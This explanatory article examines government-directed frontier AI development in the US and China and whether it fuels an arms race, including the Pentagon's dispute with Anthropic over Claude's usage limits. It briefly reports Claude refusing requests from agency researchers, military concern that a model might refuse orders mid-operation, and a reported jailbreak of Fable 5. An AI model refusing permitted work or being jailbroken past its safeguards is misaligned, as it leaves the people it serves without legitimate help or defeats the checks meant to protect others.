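# Government-directed development of frontier AI with private companies, and the risk of an arms race

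## What government-directed AI development is, and why people fear a race

In government-directed AI development, private companies build the most capable AI systems and a state decides part of what they build, for whom, and when. States have long worked this way with makers of aircraft, rockets and reactors. The AI version has drawn particular attention since 2024, when a US congressional commission proposed a national programme to build human-level AI. The main objection is that when a state takes charge of its leading AI companies, a rival government may infer that the programme is military and respond with one of its own.

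### Frontier AI, computing power and weights

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and *frontier labs* are the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Frontier AI is a *dual-use technology*, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. For example, the same system can write payroll software and search an enemy's software for security flaws. *AGI* (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, and *superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds them.

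Engineers train a frontier model by running a learning procedure over enormous amounts of text, code and images. This takes specialised chips, housed in data centres, and the electricity to run them. Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that training at the frontier needs many thousands of advanced chips, and they think other countries can probably see much of such projects for that reason.

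Training produces a very large file of numbers, the *model weights*. Anyone with this file and enough chips can run the model without paying to train it again. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese models released this way, called *open-weight models*, are already widely used across the American economy. Other developers keep their weights secret, but spies can steal them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing weights unless their own government helps. So a lab has some reason to want its government involved even if nobody is racing.

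### What counts as government direction

In *co-development*, a government and private firms jointly supply the goals, money, computing power, data or staff to build a technology. In the Genesis Mission, a US programme begun in November 2025, the Department of Energy provides scientific data and supercomputers while companies provide models and engineers. *Government direction* is the state's power to decide what a company builds, when the company releases it, and who may use it and for what purpose. The two often occur together, but a state can provide computing time without directing the recipients, or order a lab to hold back a model without supplying anything.

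Under the US Defense Production Act, the president can compel companies to accept national defence contracts. The president can also control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a government AGI project with these powers might end frontier training everywhere else in the country just by taking up the chips, without changing who owns any company. Whether the law allows this is contested, especially without agreement from Congress and the courts. Growing state control over a company that stays privately owned is called *soft nationalisation*.

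Ordinary regulation, by contrast, sets conditions on an activity but leaves its aims to the company. For example, as Hastings-Woodhouse describes it, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required a company planning to train a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion) to notify the government, outline its plans for reducing hazards, and disclose the results of its tests for dangerous abilities. The order did not tell companies which tests to run or which models to build. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

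In ordinary purchasing, a government buys an existing product as it is. A tax office that buys ten thousand chatbot subscriptions, on the terms any bank would get, isn't directing the chatbot's development. If the office instead pays a company to build a new version and chooses what it can do, the purchase starts to become co-development.

Under state ownership, the government holds legal title. China inaugurated a state-owned National Data Group in the autumn of 2026, according to *All Announcements*, a page of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which made the 2024 proposal. A government can also own a plant without owning the firm that runs it. USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) proposed a drone factory that the Defense Department would own and a competitively chosen contractor would run.

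Some cases fall between these categories. On 29 September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord on frontier model safety with President Trump. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) classes it among that month's voluntary measures, and Congress passed no binding safeguards alongside it. Whether such an accord amounts to direction depends on what would have happened to a company that refused to sign, which the text rarely reveals. A rough test for all of these cases is whether the company could have refused and built something else.

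### Arms race, technology race, commercial race

The word "race" is at least as slippery as "direction". The essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, share no single definition of it, and the volume's separate team of editors points to an article by Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre that counts five separate races between the United States and China alone. Three senses are enough for most purposes:

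- An *arms race* is a competition in which rival states build up military capability in response to one another.
- A *technology race* is a competition to reach a new capability first, whether or not it is a weapon.
- A *commercial race* is a competition among companies for customers, revenue and investment.

Suppose a company fills a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips and uses them to train a better office assistant, because a competitor has been taking its customers. The data centre is part of a commercial race. If the government then pays the company to use the chips to train a system that can do a scientist's whole job, because it wants one before any other country has one, the data centre becomes part of a technology race, even if the only planned uses are in medicine. If the defence ministry later reserves half the chips for planning cyberattacks because a rival's ministry has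 done the same, the data centre becomes part of an arms race.

Government direction of AI development may not change anything a satellite can photograph. The chips, power lines and cooling plant are the same, and quite possibly the model weights are too. The differences lie in contracts and orders, which states tend to keep secret. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that the civilian and military applications of AI are often functionally identical, so even an inspector inside the building might not be able to tell the difference.

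In international relations, a *security dilemma* is a situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe. It requires no ill will. Suppose one government pays a lab to build a system that finds flaws in the software of its power grid, so that engineers can repair them. The same system can find flaws in a neighbour's grid. The neighbour cannot check what the system is for, so it funds one of its own, and the first government takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Both have spent money and are more exposed than before. A security dilemma can lead to an arms race, but a state with aggressive aims can also start an arms race without any misunderstanding.

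In an arms race, strictly defined, each side builds up in response to the other. Two countries that expand their AI programmes for domestic reasons, at a pace neither would change if the other stopped, are not in one, though from outside they may look exactly as if they are racing.

### What people fear from a race

The most common fear is that a race would make developers rush. Miles Brundage, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that fierce rivalry gives companies and countries an incentive to cut corners on safety and security, and that this is already happening in the commercial sector. As AI systems grow more capable, the consequences of cutting corners grow from faulty products to catastrophic security failures. Another fear is that a race could provoke an attack. Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, so a state that expected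 its rival to gain a decisive weapon might strike first, even if the weapon was technically infeasible.

Other contributors doubt parts of this. James Fearon thinks AGI will not give any state a reliable way to destroy a nuclear rival's arsenal. If so, the great powers would remain as vulnerable to one another as they are now, and the worst predictions about war are overstated. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI when governments must guess at each other's progress. On that view, a faster and more transparent race could be safer than a slow and secret one. Nobody has watched two states race to AGI, so all four are reasoning from theory and from the nuclear age. The disagreement between Brundage and Kreps still matters for state direction, because a defence ministry has more reason to hide its progress than a company with products to sell. If Kreps is right, that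 secrecy could do more harm than a national programme's speed.

Moving AI development from companies to the state may also change which dangers are largest. Barnett and Scher compared a US national project with a "light-touch" world in which companies keep building frontier AI under little supervision. They rated the risk of losing control of AI as high in both. They rated the risk of misuse by criminals and terrorists as low under a national project and high under light-touch, but the risks of war and of the lasting entrenchment of a bad regime as high under a national project and middling under light-touch. These ratings are judgements from an institute that wants an international halt to frontier AI and finds both options unacceptable. The comparison is still useful because Barnett and Scher list racing as a drawback of both options, as an "arms race" under the national project and "corporate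 racing" under light-touch.

### How the idea entered American policy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described the best-known version of a national project in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He predicted that the US government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He imagined the government working with the labs much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, not buying them. They might form a joint venture with cloud companies, which would be co-development under heavy government direction.

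Barnett and Scher based their national-project scenario on accounts by Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In the scenario, the US government races to build advanced AI and then uses its lead to establish unilateral control over AI development worldwide. Lau and colleagues report that by September 2026 Amodei was calling on the industry to slow down, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI had pledged to do so. Aschenbrenner's forecast can't be judged yet because the period he named begins in 2027.

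The proposal reached Congress within months of his essays. It came from the USCC, a twelve-member advisory commission that Congress created in 2000 to report each year on what trade with China means for national security. The Commission's annual report of 19 November 2024 made 32 recommendations. The first, as MeriTalk reported, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the wartime American effort that produced the atomic bomb. The Commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would also "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The second requirement is a different standard, closer to superintelligence than to what most people mean by AGI.

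The proposal would give the executive branch authority and funding for broad multiyear contracts with leading AI companies. The Commission also wanted the Pentagon to give the project its top priority rating, which puts an order ahead of a supplier's other business. Hyperdimensional's *questions unasked and unanswered*, a newsletter essay on AI policy, describes how this single item in a long report lit up every AI policy researcher's phone at once. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, defended the proposal in a Reuters story carried by ThePrint, saying "China is racing towards AGI". His example of how government and industry might speed things up together was faster permits for data centres, which is a much more modest measure than the name Manhattan Project suggests.

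The Commission's 2025 report made 28 recommendations, and none of those with a published text repeats the call for an AGI programme. The commissioners instead applied the language of racing to quantum computing, asking for a "Quantum First" national goal by 2030. On AI, they concentrated on denying China advanced hardware. They wanted tracking technology for export-controlled chips and a rule that would let Chinese customers rent the most powerful exportable chips through the cloud but not buy them. One recommendation, on advanced technology competition between the United States and China, is in a classified annex, so the public list cannot show whether the commissioners dropped the AGI proposal.

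Their next report, USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), appeared on 18 November 2026 and devotes a chapter to China's bid to control AI "from wafer to weights". According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of its 30 recommendations, the commissioners want independent security reviews before anyone uses Chinese open-weight models in critical infrastructure, for national security work or to handle sensitive personal data. They also want exporters of advanced AI chips to certify that sales to China will not reduce the manufacturing capacity that American users need. The summary mentions no AGI programme. The Commission is still interested in the contest with China, and USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper from March, describes a struggle over AI that will shape the global balance of power for decades. But its published advice has shifted since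 2024, from building AGI first towards restricting what China can buy and checking which Chinese models Americans can safely run.

### Cause or response

Helberg justified the 2024 programme by claiming that China had already begun a race. Barnett and Scher list an arms race among the harms of such a programme. Both views could be right about different stages. A commercial race among labs may draw governments in, and their involvement may then turn it into an arms race. It is also possible that neither the race nor government involvement causes the other, and that visible progress in AI would lead Washington and Beijing to step in at about the same time, each regardless of what the other did.

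To judge whether an American programme provoked China, it is better to compare what Chinese leaders did with what they would have done without it. If they would have spent the same sums, with the same secrecy and the same military orders, the American programme adds to the amount of AI in the world without adding to the race. If they changed any of these because of the American programme, it provoked them, at least in part. The order of events cannot settle the question, because governments act on forecasts. A state can respond in 2024 to a rival programme that it expects in 2027, so its response will come first on a timeline and look like the cause.

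Evidence of that kind is hard to get, and official reasoning sometimes makes it harder. When the USCC argued for its quantum goal in 2025, it wrote that it "presumes" China is racing to build code-breaking quantum computers and is probably hiding its most advanced work. Someone who assumes both the race and the concealment can interpret even a lack of visible Chinese activity as a sign of a race. Applied to frontier AI, the same reasoning could start the race it is meant to respond to, though its assumptions could also be correct. It remains unclear whether state direction of private AI companies causes racing or whether governments adopt it because a race is already under way.

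## How the US government directs its AI companies

The US government owns no frontier lab and does not license frontier models. It still influences what the labs do, through voluntary pledges, science partnerships, early testing, military contracts and, in 2026, threats. Four questions help to show how much direction each of these involves:

- Who decides what the company builds?
- Who gets access to a new model first?
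- Who sets the permitted uses?
- Who can stop a release?

The answers often differ for the same instrument. For example, a government can see every model early but have no say over its use, and a military buyer can dictate how its own copy is used while the public version goes on sale unchanged. A rival trying to tell whether a programme is military would learn most from the answers about design and use. The table shows how much say the government has under each of the main American instruments, roughly from weakest to strongest.

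| Instrument | What the company builds | First access | Permitted uses | Stopping a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety accord of September 2026 | None | None | None | None |
| Genesis Mission science projects | Some, within the projects | None announced | None announced | None |
| Government testing before release | None | Yes, if the company agrees | None | No formal power |
| Pentagon contracts | Little | None announced | Any lawful use of its own copies | None |
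| Excluding a company as a supply-chain risk | None | None | Pressure to accept the Pentagon's terms | None |
| Orders under the Defense Production Act | Contested | Yes | Arguable, untested | Unclear |
| Restriction on Anthropic's model Fable 5 | None | None | None | Yes, for a time |

### Pledges, partnerships and early testing

The September accord leaves all four decisions with the six companies that signed it: Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. The agreement seems to carry no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. The companies promised to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended. They also promised to keep their tools from hacking into other systems, as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reported.

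On 4 October Trump announced a task force to follow up, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its name, the Super Intelligence Force, comes from an order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so it does not refer to superintelligence in the usual sense.

The task force and the companies agreed on deadlines on 3 December. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place. The commitment on board oversight is softer. In the White House wording quoted by CNA (2026), companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors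 to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Missing a deadline would embarrass a company, but the government has announced no penalty for it.

The task force's second job is to keep the United States ahead in AI. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), relaying Reuters, reported that the task force has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play. Clayton had already told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". So the officials who will advise on government direction already think of AI as a race.

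The Genesis Mission gives the government some say over what companies build. Trump launched it by executive order to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI among the organizations that had signed memorandums of understanding by 18 December. Some signatories already had projects with the department, while others had only expressed interest.

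The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced that partners had committed more than $800 million by July 2026. The total includes cash, computing time and credits, cloud services, access to models and staff expertise, so it depends partly on how companies price their own products. The department selects the projects, and the companies supply much of the resources for them. This arrangement is co-development with narrow direction, because the department has not announced any say over any lab's next commercial model.

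The mission also has a national security side. Its consortium includes five plants and sites of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, and the December announcement invited proposals for AI capabilities in national security. A foreign analyst reading the press releases could reasonably take Genesis for a science programme, a weapons programme or both.

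The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, gives the government early access to frontier models by testing them before release under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic took part first, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in 2026. The Commerce Department announced the additions on a web page that it soon took down. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats the removal as a sign of how unsettled the government's policy was.

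Trump's executive order of June 2026 extended this approach. It created a voluntary 30-day process for labs to give the government access to frontier models before release, with classified tests and protection for the companies' secrets. The order rejected any licence or advance clearance for these models. The Cairo Review calls the result state access without formal state control.

The labs' cooperation may not be entirely voluntary. The Cairo Review also relays reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access and regular consultation around big launches. The labs need official goodwill for chips, electricity, building permits and contracts, so refusing could harm their business even if it is legal. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much pressure the labs face, partly because the government kept its August framework for reviewing models private (Nolan 2026,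 *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

### The Pentagon's terms

Military contracts give the government much more say over how AI may be used. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. This clause prevents the supplier from forbidding any use that the law allows. SpaceX, OpenAI, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google have since signed agreements to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*.

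The clause covers only the military's own copies, so it gives the Pentagon no power over the public versions. It is broad within the military because Congress has passed few rules on AI in weapons or surveillance. When a law is vague or doesn't address a use, the department's own lawyers are the first to decide what counts as lawful.

The Pentagon (which now calls itself the Department of War) earlier accepted narrower terms from Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of how that arrangement broke down. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. The Pentagon had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

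That autumn the Pentagon wanted Claude on a new military platform and told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them. Its military terms already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The company kept two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and kills targets without human control. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic was also concerned that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was never written to address.

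Both limits were written terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Once Claude is running on military systems, the company cannot see what users ask it, alter the model or shut it down. Anthropic might never have known if the Pentagon had broken the terms.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised these concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the military and its partners. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to provide Claude without the limits. Calling the company a danger is hard to reconcile with calling it indispensable.

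Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence. On 3 March he signed the formal designation. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the four-page risk assessment, emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "we are very close here".

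### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It won in one and lost in the other.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising the government's views on AI, and had denied it a fair hearing. The statute at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic was an adversary. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. The Pentagon remained free to buy AI from other companies.

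The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, had refused in April to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges were reluctant to manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers risks from "any person". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read this wording as not requiring hostile intent. The way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company never touched the model after delivery.

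The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two incidents behind the ruling. Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had reportedly said that a possible military operation would break its terms. The California record makes both look weaker. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The complaint about the operation traced back to a remark by an unnamed executive, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The dissenting judge in Washington thought the 2018 statute also requires malicious intent.

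The courts disagree most sharply about motive. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a critic, while the Washington majority concluded that it was responding to the company's refusal of a contract term. If the Washington ruling stands, a department can exclude an American company because its terms of service restrict uses the department wants, even without suspecting sabotage. That would give the government strong influence over the uses companies permit, though it would not force any company to supply a model.

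The California judgment permanently blocks one designation, and the other remains in force for now. Contractors must remove Anthropic's products from defence work when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

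The Pentagon has not softened its position on Anthropic. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael telling CNBC on 20 November that the company is "definitely" still a risk because its terms rule out developing weapons and managing battles. Michael also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, and two weeks later he attended its meeting with the companies, including Anthropic, about their safety deadlines.

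### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Hegseth never carried out his other threat, to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, so no court has ruled on it. The Act dates from the Korean War and contains several powers, some much stronger than others, which Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. Rozenshtein, a law professor, later filed a brief on Anthropic's side, but he concludes there that the government has some of the better arguments.

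The mildest power is to collect information, and Biden's 2023 reporting order relied on it. The government can also require a company to fill its order before anyone else's. Agencies use this second power regularly, including for software. If the government used it for Claude, it would get priority access to the same product other customers get.

The powers to compel contracts and control distribution go much further, and the president can attach whatever conditions to distribution he thinks national defence requires. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War and redirected medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. Presidents have rarely used the power over distribution since the 1950s, so its limits are uncertain. What the government can demand depends largely on whether the company already makes it, because under the default rules a company can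 reject an order for an item it does not supply.

If the Pentagon had demanded Claude without the two contractual limits, it could have argued that this was the same product on different terms, since the model itself would not change. Anthropic could have replied that the limits are part of what it sells and that it offers nobody an unrestricted Claude. Rozenshtein thinks neither argument is decisive, though the broad language about conditions arguably favours the government.

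A demand to retrain Claude so that it no longer refused certain tasks would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Courts have been sceptical when agencies find vast powers in vague statutes, though the government could point out that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. Rozenshtein compares such a demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One judge refused to order Apple to do this, but the FBI was relying on a weaker law, so the comparison is imperfect. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment, if choices about a model's training count as expression.

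The Washington ruling makes this distinction more important. If the Pentagon's real worry is that Claude's training could make it refuse an order in battle, deleting two clauses from a contract would not solve the problem. The Pentagon would need Claude to be retrained, and that demand has the weaker legal basis.

A threat to use the Act can work even if no case reaches court. Defying an order under the Act is a crime, so a company would probably comply under protest and then sue, though many would settle first. When Rozenshtein wrote in February 2026, the Act's latest extension ran only through September, so any threat after that depends on Congress having extended it again.

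### Stopping a release and buying a stake

Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. After Fable 5 launched in June 2026, the government temporarily restricted access to it. Anthropic said officials believed they had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to Anthropic, reportedly gave the warning. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions.

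This is a hard case because the government used a power that nobody had clearly given it. The June order had just rejected advance clearance, and The Cairo Review concludes that cloud companies, the lab, intelligence agencies and the White House improvised the decision among themselves. Of the American instruments so far, this one came closest to a veto over a release, and it had the least visible legal basis. Because some details are classified, it is hard to say whether Anthropic obeyed an order or gave in to a strong request. If the test is whether the company could have refused, the answer may depend on what officials said they would do next.

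Public ownership, by contrast, would have a clear legal form but might give the government little direction over AI companies. Trump raised the idea of government stakes in leading AI labs in early June 2026. The precedent is Intel, the chipmaker in which the government took a stake of just under 10 per cent in 2025, without a seat on the board. A similar holding in a lab would give the government a share of the profits but would not formally settle any of the four questions. A special share with a veto over releases would give it far more control than a tenth of the ordinary stock.

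A government stake in a lab could still change how officials behave. A government that profits from a lab's sales has a financial reason to allow the release of a questionable model, and might find it awkward to label the same company a security risk. No terms have been published, so these effects are speculative.

The Cairo Review considers American soft nationalisation already under way and expects it to move in stages. The government would first monitor labs through reports and tests, then attach conditions to training and release, and later bring labs into classified work with priority claims on their computing power. It would formally nationalise them only if these steps failed or a crisis struck. The events of 2026 have not followed that order closely. Labs were doing classified work for the Pentagon before there was any settled system for reviewing releases, and officials restricted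 Fable 5 while early access was still voluntary. Separate agencies seem instead to have taken whatever control they needed at the time, which would make American direction hard for anyone abroad to predict.

### Trading control for competence

Political scientists who study delegation describe a trade-off between competence and control, sometimes called the governor's dilemma. A state that cannot build something itself has to rely on outside experts. Their expertise makes them hard to command, because officials struggle to tell whether a refusal is technically sound and cannot quickly replace the people who refuse. The state can regain control by writing stricter contracts, building the thing itself or choosing more obedient suppliers, but each may leave it with a worse product.

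The government has less leverage over private companies that lead a military technology but earn most of their money from other customers. Unlike a warship builder, which has few customers besides navies, a frontier lab can survive losing the Pentagon's business. Anthropic told the court that the sanctions threatened several billion dollars of its 2026 revenue, but it still held to its limits.

If the theory is right, a state should accept an expert's conditions when it has no good substitute and otherwise insist on control. Much of the dispute fits this prediction. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's limits while it was bringing Claude into classified work. By February 2026, Hegseth could point to other suppliers that asked for less, so the Pentagon had less to lose by insisting on control. The government kept working with Anthropic in the one area where the company seemed clearly ahead, finding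 software flaws. Within weeks of the ban, officials were discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's model for that work. News reports at the time said that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment". The military also used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the contract talks had collapsed.

The size of the punishment fits the theory less well. A buyer who only wanted a more obedient supplier could have ended the contract, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the switch. The government instead tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor. Perhaps it wanted to frighten the remaining labs into accepting its terms, which would let it keep their competence without giving up control. But Lin's finding of retaliation suggests a simpler explanation, that officials were angry at Anthropic for criticising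 them in public, and the theory does little to account for anger.

The Pentagon's best argument is that competence and control cannot be separated in war. A commander cannot rely on a model that might refuse an order in the middle of an operation, however well it performs otherwise. By this argument, the Pentagon gave up nothing when it dropped Claude for combat use. Amodei argued instead that a model that makes mistakes about whom to kill is not competent for that job, and that the limits on Claude's use were a warning about its quality. Deciding between these arguments would take evidence on how Claude and its replacements perform in military use, and the Pentagon has published none.

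## How China steers private AI companies

The Chinese government has much more power over private companies than the American government does, which is partly why it has less need to take them over. In his Cairo Review essay on nationalisation, the technology analyst Paul Triolo calls the Chinese approach *state steering*. The state leaves companies in private hands but influences their choices by controlling things they need, such as computing power, capital, data and permission to operate. A lab that ignores official priorities may not break any rules, but it gives up cheap resources that its competitors will take.

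### The tools

The government's steering starts with the five-year plan, which sets out what ministries, provinces and state-owned companies should support. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) reports that the current plan, for 2026 to 2030, directs party bodies to take "extraordinary measures" to make China more self-reliant in technology. The plan also covers government purchases of computing services, AI model evaluation and AI risk management. Little of this binds private labs directly, but they can see years ahead where public money will go.

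The plan's main AI programme, *AI Plus*, aims to spread AI through industry, services, science and government. The Ukrainian outlet ITnews reports targets of 70 per cent penetration of the economy by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, though such percentages depend heavily on what officials count as using AI. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa cites official figures showing that just over 30 per cent of larger manufacturers used AI at the end of 2025. Because the targets measure use, a country could meet them with models well behind the frontier. This fits the view in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (Chan, 2026) that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI, though others dispute that view.

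The state can steer AI companies more directly through computing power, because whoever runs the data centres it backs can decide which labs get cheap capacity. Since 2022, the East Data, West Computing project has placed clusters of data centres in western and inland regions such as Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, where land and electricity are cheap. 24 Chasa, citing Bloomberg, reports that Beijing is preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on new data centres over five years.

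*China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) reports that purchasing mandates and informal guidance push state-linked data centres away from the American chipmaker Nvidia and towards Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. This guarantees Chinese chipmakers some demand while their products are still behind Nvidia's. It also gives labs a reason to make their models run on Chinese chips. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that GLM-5, a large model released in February 2026 by the Beijing lab Zhipu, is compatible with Huawei's chips.

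State bodies are also investors and partners. The House Homeland Security Committee found that leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. For example, Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had raised $257 million in a series of state-backed investments, according to a March 2025 Reuters report cited by Lin. A minority shareholder usually cannot give a company orders, but a lab that is losing money has to consider what the investors who might fund its next model want.

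Registration gives the state something close to a veto over public release. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with regulators before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to everyone at the end of that month, after receiving approval. The American government had no comparable procedure when it restricted Fable 5.

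The Communist Party's own channels are the hardest tool to observe, because what passes through the party committees at many large private companies rarely becomes public. Officials are more open about the party's role at state-owned companies. When Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang inaugurated the National Data Group in October 2026, he told it to uphold party leadership in every part of its formation and development, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet.

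### The October 2026 guidelines and the National Data Group

On 9 October 2026, the party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued joint guidelines on "new quality productive forces", Xi Jinping's term for growth based on advanced technology. National Law Review's *China Issues Opinion on Developing New Quality Productive Forces* (2026) includes a partial translation. The guidelines set 19 tasks, including carrying out AI Plus in full and supplying more computing power, algorithms and data. Another is to build systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies.

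One provision gives officials a way to steer companies without giving them orders. If a company's own research project meets a national strategic need, officials can upgrade it to a national project, and capable private companies can lead major national projects. Because the state selects from work that companies propose, this resembles the Genesis Mission more than a ministry assigning projects, though a Chinese company might find it harder to refuse than an American one.

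The same guidelines also warn against blind investment and "swarm-like" rushes into high-tech sectors, and say that officials responsible for major losses will be held accountable, according to The Business Times' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026). This threat to officials suggests that Beijing has trouble controlling local governments as well as private companies. A second document, on joining scientific and industrial innovation, followed on 21 October. Both are "Opinions", which set policy direction but generally have no binding legal force, as National Law Review's *China Issues “Opinions on Promoting the Deep Integration of Technological Innovation* (2026) explains. Their effect will depend on the budgets and rules that follow.

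China inaugurated the National Data Group on 20 October in Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing, as the hundredth state-owned company under direct central control. Global Times' *China establishes National Data Group in Xiong'an* (2026) says the group's task is to develop and use data resources, partly to help China seize opportunities in AI. The News International's *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy* adds that state telecoms and power companies back it. The National Data Administration, a government agency founded in 2023, will keep writing the rules while the group does the commercial work.

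Chinese officials have treated data as a factor of production, like land or capital, since 2020. USCC's *How China Is Turning Data into Capital* (2026) describes the government-led exchanges and accounting rules that have since allowed companies to trade it. Separate government departments still hold much of the data a lab might want and don't share it. The Chinese technology site ITHome counts more than 100 existing local data groups, and expects the national group to build shared infrastructure across regions, including for scheduling computing power.

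If the group succeeds, the state will own a major source of training data and perhaps help decide who gets computing time, without owning any labs. The group could sell to all labs on equal terms, which would help the whole industry, or favour those that cooperate. It is too new for anyone to know which it will do.

### Military-civil fusion as policy and as result

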